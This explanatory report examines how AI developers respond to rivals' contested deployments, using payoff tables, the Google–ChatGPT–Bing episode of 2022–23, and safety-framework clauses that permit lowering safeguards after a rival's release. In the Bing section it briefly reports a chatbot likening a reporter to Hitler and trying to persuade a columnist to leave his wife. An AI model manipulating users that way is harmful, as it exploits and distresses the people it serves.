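# How AI developers respond when a rival commits to a contested deployment

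## What a developer can do once a rival has committed

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier models. When one of them finishes a model, it decides whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as refusals, filters, access limits and protection of the weights (the model's learned parameters). By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary.

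Competition complicates the decision because a rival may already have released what a more cautious developer would have withheld. A contested deployment is a release, contract or mode of use that informed people, often including rival developers, think the company should withhold or protect better. A rival is committed when it can no longer easily turn back because it has launched the product, signed the contract, published the weights or staked its reputation on a date.

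### Four responses, and how firmly the rival is bound

A developer whose rival has committed can match, delay, escalate or decline. Matching means offering a comparable product or accepting comparable terms. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began talking about releasing an open model soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines with its own in January 2025. Delaying means postponing one's own release until some condition is met. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its newest model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

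Escalating means going beyond the rival by offering more capability, wider access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI reportedly wanted its open model to outperform other open models, which would be escalation in capability. Declining means staying out and accepting the commercial or political disadvantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a company that forgoes revenue by refusing to build a kind of facial recognition system that may undermine civil liberties. A developer can respond in several of these ways in a single episode. OpenAI set out to match its rivals, reportedly aimed to outperform them, and then postponed its release.

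A developer's options depend partly on how firmly its rival is committed. An announcement is easy to withdraw. OpenAI scheduled the release of its open model for a particular week in July 2025, then postponed it indefinitely. In September 2026 it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). If the rival has launched an online service, it can switch the service off or restrict access because it controls the machines, though it loses revenue and may lose customers. A contract is harder to escape because renegotiation needs the other party's consent and usually means losing money or goodwill.

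Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot later recall the copies. Altman gave this as a reason for the 2025 postponement: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone with access to the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

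### Two payoff tables

Game theory can help compare these choices. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each either hold back a risky product or deploy it, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both deploy, each gets 1. If only one deploys, the one that holds back gets 0. The two tables differ only in the payoff for deploying alone, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game (also called the stag hunt). A's payoff comes first in each cell.

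Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Assurance game:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A deploys | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by deploying whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B deploys. The same is true for B, so both deploy and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. In the assurance game, A does best by copying B. It gets 3 instead of 2 by holding back when B does, and 1 instead of 0 by deploying when B does. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual deployment, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

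Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B holds back. In the assurance game, restraint brings A an expected payoff of 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, and deployment brings 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, deployment brings 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. This exceeds the 3*p* from restraint by 1 at every value of *p*, so A does better by deploying however much it trusts B.

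Askell and colleagues state the rule in general form. Write *a* for the payoff from mutual restraint, *b* for restraint alone, *c* for deploying alone and *d* for mutual deployment. Holding back is rational if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. For an assurance game, where *a* exceeds *c* and *d* exceeds *b*, this rearranges to a threshold:

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]

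With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 1/2. If the payoff from deploying alone were 2.5 instead of 2, A would need to believe the chance that B will hold back is above two thirds. If the payoff from holding back alone were 0.5, the threshold would fall to one third. Anything that raises the payoff from holding back alone, or lowers the payoff from deploying alone, therefore reduces how much a developer must trust its rival before it holds back.

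The exact threshold deserves less weight than the ordering of the payoffs, because the threshold also depends on their sizes, which are much harder to estimate. The ordering is enough to tell which game the developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for rushing to artificial general intelligence, uses similar tables and warns readers not to rely on particular numbers.

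It is unclear which of the two games describes the AI industry. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the prisoner's dilemma account, arguing that racing increases various risks and may have a smaller upside than supporters think. Askell and colleagues also say that being first may be worth less than people assume, because a later entrant can free-ride on the leader's research and see more of the market and the regulations before it moves. They add that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game, because each side can punish a breach later. But they expect cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together, since a small lead is then worth more.

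One exchange in September 2026 looks like the assurance game. Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, and on the same day Altman wrote that OpenAI "will do the same", as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported. This is weak evidence, because neither company had to give up a product to admit evaluators. An agreement to hold products back would also meet a legal obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists an agreed development pause among the useful forms of cooperation, but warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating at all. Rivals who cannot safely discuss restraint will find it harder to raise each other's estimate of *p*.

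### When the rival has already deployed

The reasoning about trust applies only while B's choice is still open. Once B has deployed and cannot turn back, *p* is zero and only the right-hand column of each table matters. In that column, A gets 1 by matching and 0 by holding back in both games, so matching is the better reply and A's earlier goodwill makes no difference.

If a rival could still withdraw, *p* is somewhat above zero. For example, if B runs an online service under heavy criticism, A might hold back in the hope that B will retreat. With the assurance-game numbers, holding back makes sense only if A puts the chance of a retreat at one half or more. Once B has published its weights, it cannot retreat, so *p* is zero.

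A developer that still declines must be weighing something the tables omit. Suppose deploying lowers its payoff by an extra *k*, whatever the rival does. Matching the rival then yields 1 − *k* and declining yields 0, so declining is better if *k* exceeds 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a *k* above 1 also removes the temptation to deploy alone, because 4 − *k* falls below 3. The practical question is what could make *k* that large.

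Askell and colleagues credit liability, regulation and damage to reputation with preventing a race to the bottom on safety in older industries such as pharmaceuticals. They say these pressures may be weaker in AI because buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would exceed what the company or its insurer could pay.

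A developer may also be able to influence rivals through recruitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. Investors may also reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market opening after it announced the November delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. Amodei also presented the delay as proactive, so the rise does not show how investors would treat a company that held back while a rival took its customers.

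A developer may also care about the harm itself. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to analyse a kind of worst case, but they do not find the assumption plausible, because the people who run and staff companies care what their products do. A developer that counts injury to outsiders as its own loss may have a large *k* even where no court or customer would impose one. Those who disagree can reply that the rival's product has already done most of the damage. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists.

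The tables also represent a process of months or years as a single move. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) avoids this simplification by modelling a race over time under a shared risk of disaster.

### Conditional commitments, triggers and fallback plans

A developer can decide how to respond before its rival moves. It can make a conditional commitment, publicly stating what it will do if a named event, the trigger, occurs. The Carnegie Endowment primer calls the most common kind an if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these commitments as a key part of safety frameworks. Under Amazon's framework, for example, the company will not publicly deploy a model that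 reaches the framework's critical capability thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

Some triggers are easier for an outsider to check than others. The Carnegie primer gives an example in which the trigger is a model's ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The primer describes this person as probably college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. No one can run that experiment directly, so testers substitute easier tasks and the developer acts on early warning signs, before the capability is clearly present. Two evaluators could still disagree about the same evidence. Outsiders can check even less in the case of Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, because that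 trigger is a belief inside the company, which only the company can report.

A rival's conduct can also be a trigger, either binding a developer to a promise or releasing it from one. The Carnegie primer suggests that early voluntary commitments might contain "escape clauses" that let a developer stop complying if someone outside the arrangement is close to building more capable models. Such a clause protects a careful company from being overtaken, but it also means that the promise may lapse when competition is fiercest.

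A fallback plan is what the developer has prepared to do if its preferred course fails or its rivals do not reciprocate. Without one, a developer whose safeguards are not ready when the trigger occurs can only break its commitment or stop for an unknown time and bear the full loss. If a rival is already selling a comparable product, each month of keeping the commitment gives the developer a payoff of 0 instead of 1, as the tables show. Competitors can work this out in advance, so they will find the commitment less credible.

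Developers can prepare in ways that raise *b*, the payoff from restraint when the rival does not reciprocate. A company that expects a dangerous capability in two years can start hiring security and misuse specialists now, so that any pause is short. The Carnegie primer counts this kind of planning among the main benefits of if-then commitments, and reports Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. A developer could also release the model only to vetted customers at first, which would earn some revenue while the wider release is delayed.

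A fallback can also influence the rival's decision. If B knows that A will match promptly, B can expect the payoff from deploying alone to last only briefly before both drop to 1, which makes mutual restraint at 3 more attractive. The threat must be believable, and its trigger must be clear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, outlines such a plan for the United States and China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Readers may doubt that the plan is politically realistic, but it specifies the order of steps and the condition for moving between them.

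### Four questions for each case

It is easier to compare how companies act towards their rivals if the same questions are asked about each one. Did the developer state beforehand the condition under which it would act? Was that condition met? Did the developer then do what it had said it would? If not, did it change its stated policy first, and did it do so openly?

The question about timing comes first because a company can describe almost any decision as principled after the event. Outsiders can compare the decision with a dated text written before the rival moved. Twenty companies signed one such text, the 2024 Seoul commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their undertaking, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below their thresholds.

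The hardest point to settle is often whether the trigger occurred. Beaumont reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would resume training its most advanced models only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. Outsiders can see that training has resumed, but they can't tell whether OpenAI is confident in its safeguards. When the trigger is a rival's launch, the public record is usually better, although the parties may still dispute whether the rival's product is comparable.

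A developer has good reason to check what rivals do as well as what they promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, even though publishing a framework is far easier than withholding a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on the security of model weights.

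A developer may also revise a promise before it comes due, sometimes for good reasons, such as a badly chosen threshold or a change in the evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its promise. It contrasts these cases with the third version of Anthropic's framework, which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally but came with extensive public reasoning. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such documents, describes an earlier edit to Anthropic's framework that replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". After an edit like that, a company can comply with its current framework while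 doing what the older text ruled out, so it is fairer to judge the company against the wording in force when the rival committed.

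## Google's response to ChatGPT and the new Bing, 2022–2023

### Two companies that held back

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, at least two other companies had built comparable chatbots and kept them from the general public. Google's was LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Grant and Metz (2022) wrote in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT and that Google researchers had developed ChatGPT's core technology. Google had also announced a similar system, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people with knowledge of the process cited in the New York Times' April 2023 investigation, *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

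Google's leaders explained their caution at a staff meeting in early December 2022, after an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, answered that the company had similar capabilities but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), Dean said that such models "can make stuff up" and were not ready for a broad rollout, and that Google ran more "reputational risk" than a small startup.

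Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave much the same explanation three years later. He said at Stanford that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things (*Sergey Brin*, 2025). He was calling the delay a mistake, so he had less reason to make it sound principled than executives answering a complaint about lateness. Grant and Metz also gave a commercial reason: chatbots do not suit digital advertising, which had brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in 2021.

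Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company decided to use the model for safety research rather than release it. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* adds that the company gave selected researchers access from 2022, before Claude was on sale.

Accounts of why Anthropic withheld Claude differ in emphasis. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, reported that employees feared misuse. Amodei told Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He repeated this in a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, adding that a race would have left Anthropic too little time to build the systems safely. *Core views on AI safety* does not mention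 an arms race in connection with Claude, but its remarks on withholding the model directly follow a statement that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Amodei's later explanation is therefore not just hindsight, although he has made it more specific over time.

### The code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release soon raised concern inside Google about the future of its search engine, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Within three weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red". Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned to review the company's AI strategy. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023) described a slide presentation of Google's plans to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and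 demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

According to the presentation, Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, let development teams conduct some safety reviews of their own, and create a fast track called the "Green Lane" to hurry the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics. Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would instead accept less risk as its models became more powerful, but he gave no measure or date.

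Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) gives some details of the new standard, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Google scores products on their readiness for release in several categories. At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's ethical principles, advised that a product would still need 100 percent on child safety. On "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85 percent might now be enough, where staff might otherwise have aimed for 99. This is the most specific evidence that Google lowered a standard, because it includes figures and a date. It is less clear how strictly Google had enforced the old standard, since two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary.

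Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, delivered a similar message to the council of executives that reviewed advanced technology. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai said Walker had told them that releasing AI was "the company priority" and had asked for their concerns so that everyone could "get in line". Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

### Bard and the new Bing

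Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, days after Pichai had promised investors a release "very soon", according to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google's promotional video for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply. *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement* (gHacks) reported that employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" in internal messages. Fortune (2023) reported that at a staff meeting on 2 March, an employee asked management what had really happened at a demonstration that "sent our stock into a nosedive".

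This was the reputational damage that Dean had warned of two months earlier, but Google did not abandon the launch. Investors may have been reacting to the error, fearing that Google was behind Microsoft, or both, so the fall in the share price gave Google's management no clear reason to slow down.

Microsoft's launch expanded access to chatbots by putting one inside a general search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready and pressed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft ethicists and other employees warned in writing that year that the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The New York Times also reported that some staff thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that sometimes produced falsehoods. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer,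 replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

Within days, the new Bing had likened an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, to leave his wife. Both incidents occurred in long conversations. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it capped conversations at five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It began to relax the caps the following week.

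Microsoft thus reversed part of its escalation when it saw evidence of harm. It could do so easily because Bing was an online service that had so far admitted only a limited number of users. But it kept the product available, whereas it had quickly withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, when users prompted it to produce racist replies. The difference may reflect competition, since Microsoft now had a lead over Google to lose, but Bing's faults were also easier to contain. In March Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, even though it is sometimes only weeks ahead.

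### The dispute over Bard's review

Google meanwhile asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Others said it gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and answers about scuba diving that could cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg reported that nearly 7,000 people viewed a note an employee posted in February asking the company not to launch Bard.

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that she had passed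 the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

The two sides disagree about whether the edited document understated the danger, and nobody has published the two versions, which would settle the question. Both agree that two specialists advised against release, that executives with commercial responsibilities made the final decision, and that the specialists' advice did not reach those executives in its original form. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of a product labelled an "experiment", and Gennai gave the same label as the reason reviewers had no say on the launch.

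Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Some employees considered it safer than competing chatbots, and an Associated Press reviewer found it tamer than Bing and saw none of the disturbing behaviour. Google matched its competitors on timing but apparently placed tighter limits on what its chatbot would say.

### Did competition cause the change?

Google had other reasons to release a chatbot in 2023. At the December staff meeting, Dean said the company was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai said it had a lot planned for the coming year. Fortune (2022) reported that another senior executive, James Manyika, spoke on 5 December of a range of new AI products in development. Bard may therefore have been nearly ready when ChatGPT came out.

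This evidence is limited because all three men were speaking after ChatGPT's release, when Google had every reason to appear well advanced. Dean said in the same answer that the technology was not yet ready for a broad rollout. A former employee told Bloomberg that even before the code red, Google's own engineers could find it hard to get access to its most advanced models, which suggests that the company was not about to launch. The slides, the lower fairness score and Walker's instructions all date from after ChatGPT's release, and employees linked them to it. Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually, but competition appears to have brought the date forward and weakened the review. Microsoft's case is different because Nadella made his decision before ChatGPT existed as a product.

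ChatGPT may also have changed minds at Google by suggesting that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. It had a million users by early December, although Altman warned that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. Google could conclude that the reputational risk was smaller than Dean had feared. A company might revise its plans on such evidence even if it did not fear the rival. The "code red" and the founders' return suggest that Google did fear ChatGPT, but the competitive threat and the new evidence came at the same time, and the record does not show how much each influenced Google's plans.

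The payoff tables help explain why both Google and Anthropic held back at first and then released. Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma in his interview with Perrigo, but a developer in that game would have released Claude at once. Adding a fixed penalty for deploying, *k*, cannot explain Anthropic's choice either, because a *k* large enough to stop it from going first would also have stopped it from following OpenAI.

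Anthropic's conduct makes sense if releasing a model had fewer downsides once OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Amodei's own account implies this, since he says that Anthropic waited, someone else started the arms race, and "now we can release our model". Only the first company to release can start a race, so releasing Claude added less risk in March 2023 than it would have the previous summer. For Google the change was commercial, because holding back a chatbot protected its search advertising only until OpenAI offered a popular one.

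Amodei estimates that the delay probably gained the world a few months, and says that it was very expensive and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. The losses are plausible, but the benefit is less certain, because nobody knows whether a chatbot from a startup of about 50 people would have caused the same frenzy. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was "not totally clear-cut".

### What the companies had promised

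Google's AI Principles, which Pichai published in June 2018, applied throughout this period. In them, Google committed to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias and to test its systems for safety. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. A limited launch with disclaimers could satisfy the principles as long as Google's leaders believed this. The principles gave reviewers no veto and did not mention competitors. Accepting a lower fairness score because a rival had launched is harder to reconcile with the principle on bias, although the principles set no minimum scores.

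Google had therefore stated no condition beforehand that an outsider could check. The closest was Dean's remark to staff about readiness, but the reviewers and their managers disagreed about whether Bard was ready by March. Google kept its principles but changed how it applied them, and the public learned of the change from leaks. Microsoft also had written guidelines, but five current and former employees told The New York Times that the company did not enforce or follow them consistently. Microsoft limited Bing in response to events and had not promised earlier to do so.

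*Core views on AI safety* says that Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had plainly narrowed that gap, and Anthropic's conduct fits this condition. But Anthropic published the condition on 8 March 2023, the month it launched Claude, so outsiders could not have held the company to it during the months when it was holding Claude back. In the same document, Anthropic said it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

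## What safety frameworks say about a rival's release

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, neither Google nor Anthropic had said publicly how a rival's release would affect its plans. By 2025 several developers had written such conditions into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations with a published framework. It found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared the risk from their own models with the risk from rivals' models. Such a comparison could let a company lower its safeguards because a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

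### How the clauses differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches the most conditions. It covers three areas of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may deploy a model above the High threshold only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model above the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development.

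Section 4.3 of the framework deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
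- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's shorter statement that "we may adjust our requirements" after such a release. The full clause is much narrower. However, rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary safety reviews under section 4.2. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. The conditions in section 4.3 do not apply to that judgement. In principle, the group could accept weaker safeguards because rivals had already raised the baseline risk, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. Outsiders might still notice, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

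Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting the authorities. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a broader clause, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. The clause let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI did not promise to seek regulation that would bind both it and the rival, but it did promise to stay more protective than the rival, which Anthropic did not. Anthropic replaced this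 policy in February 2026.

Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, did not mention rivals' models in this way. In the second, of February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. Google removed that line in September 2025 but kept some narrower passages. In one, it says that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless all the relevant companies provide similar protection. In another, it allows itself to adjust the recommended security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Neither passage, as Williams and colleagues quote it, commits Google to announcing an adjustment.

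Rivals matter at an earlier step for Meta, when it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to reach a threshold. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival has already released a model that makes the scenario possible, Meta's model may not count as critical. Read literally, the test would also count neither model as critical if two developers released equally dangerous models in the same week, because either model alone could make the scenario possible. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

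OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's later release therefore cannot change whether a model meets the threshold, only which safeguards OpenAI then requires.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model offers "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or existing tools, which might include rivals' models.

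### The argument from marginal risk

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their clauses in any detail. Anthropic argued that if a rival had already passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's model would add little risk. OpenAI wrote that such a rival would limit how far OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk.

Suppose a rival has released an unprotected model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon. A second company can train its equally capable model to refuse to help them, but this protects nobody if the terrorists use the rival's model instead. The safeguards still cost money and take time to build. Amodei reasoned similarly about releasing Claude after ChatGPT.

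Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. The absolute risk of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate because such events are rare, whereas a company can at least test whether its new model is more capable than an older one. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

Other industries rarely relax safety measures because a rival has taken greater risks. Under a European transport principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This keeps standards from falling, as they could if new systems were compared with a careless rival's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in biosecurity research,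 where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, though those laboratories are strictly regulated.

None of the frameworks gives commercial disadvantage as a reason for these clauses, though it is an obvious one. The disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and recruits, and a company that acts early is better prepared for later regulation.

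### What a developer would have to establish

Before using such a clause, a company would need to know whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and whether lowering its own would meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not explain how companies would find out.

Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold that required them. A company judging a rival's model usually has less evidence. Published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and the rival may have used different methods. Companies have sometimes evaluated each other's models by agreement, but a developer that is neglecting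 safety may be the least willing to take part.

A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous can be cautious by assuming that it is, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But making the same assumption about a rival's model gives the company a reason to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation provides some protection against this mistake. Anthropic's clause set no standard of proof, and it applied even to a rival that was only on track to pass a threshold.

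Safeguards are also hard to compare, partly because companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons. Someone who tests a rival's chatbot can see which requests it refuses, but may miss measures the rival took before releasing it. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods. According to Williams and colleagues, companies appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge a rival's reliably. Commercial pressure may also lead them to overrate their own safeguards and underrate the rival's. Open-weight models are easier to compare because anyone can download and test them. OpenAI compared its own open-weight model with rivals' before releasing it in 2025.

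Even a company that judged both matters correctly could be wrong about the total risk. The marginal risk argument assumes that people who want to misuse AI know about the rival's dangerous model, but they might not, and might use a better-known product instead. It also assumes that they can easily switch, although an open-weight model may need computing power and technical skill that an online chatbot does not. Finally, it assumes that they gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may do more harm together.

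### A worked example

A small error in these judgements could lead to more successful attacks. As an invented example, suppose a hundred people want to carry out an attack, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding with a rival's unprotected model. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.10 = 10. A second company judges its own model equivalent and removes its safeguards, but the model is slightly better and gives each attacker a 12% chance. If all hundred switch to it, expected successes rise to 12. A capability test could plausibly miss this difference of two percentage points.

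Risk can rise even if the two models are exactly equivalent. Suppose only 40 of the hundred know about the rival's model. The other 60 use the second company's better-known product, whose safeguards hold their chance of success to 1%. Expected successes are then:

(40 × 0.10) + (60 × 0.01) = 4.6

If the second company removes its safeguards, each of the hundred attackers has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the expected number of successful attacks rises to 10. The company would be right that its model was no more dangerous than the rival's, but it would have more than doubled that number.

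OpenAI's conditions rule out this decision if the company correctly estimates who uses which model. The condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's would not be enough to rule it out, because OpenAI could let the 60 attackers' chance of success rise from 1% to 9% and still be more protective than a rival whose model gives them 10%. Only the condition about overall risk rules it out, and OpenAI does not define what counts as a "meaningful" increase.

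Small increases can also accumulate. If six developers lower their safeguards one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 5%, the same 10 expected successes would grow to about 13.4.

| Developers that have lowered their safeguards | Expected successes | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 11.0 | 10% |
| 3 | 11.6 | 16% |
| 4 | 12.2 | 22% |
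| 5 | 12.8 | 28% |
| 6 | 13.4 | 34% |

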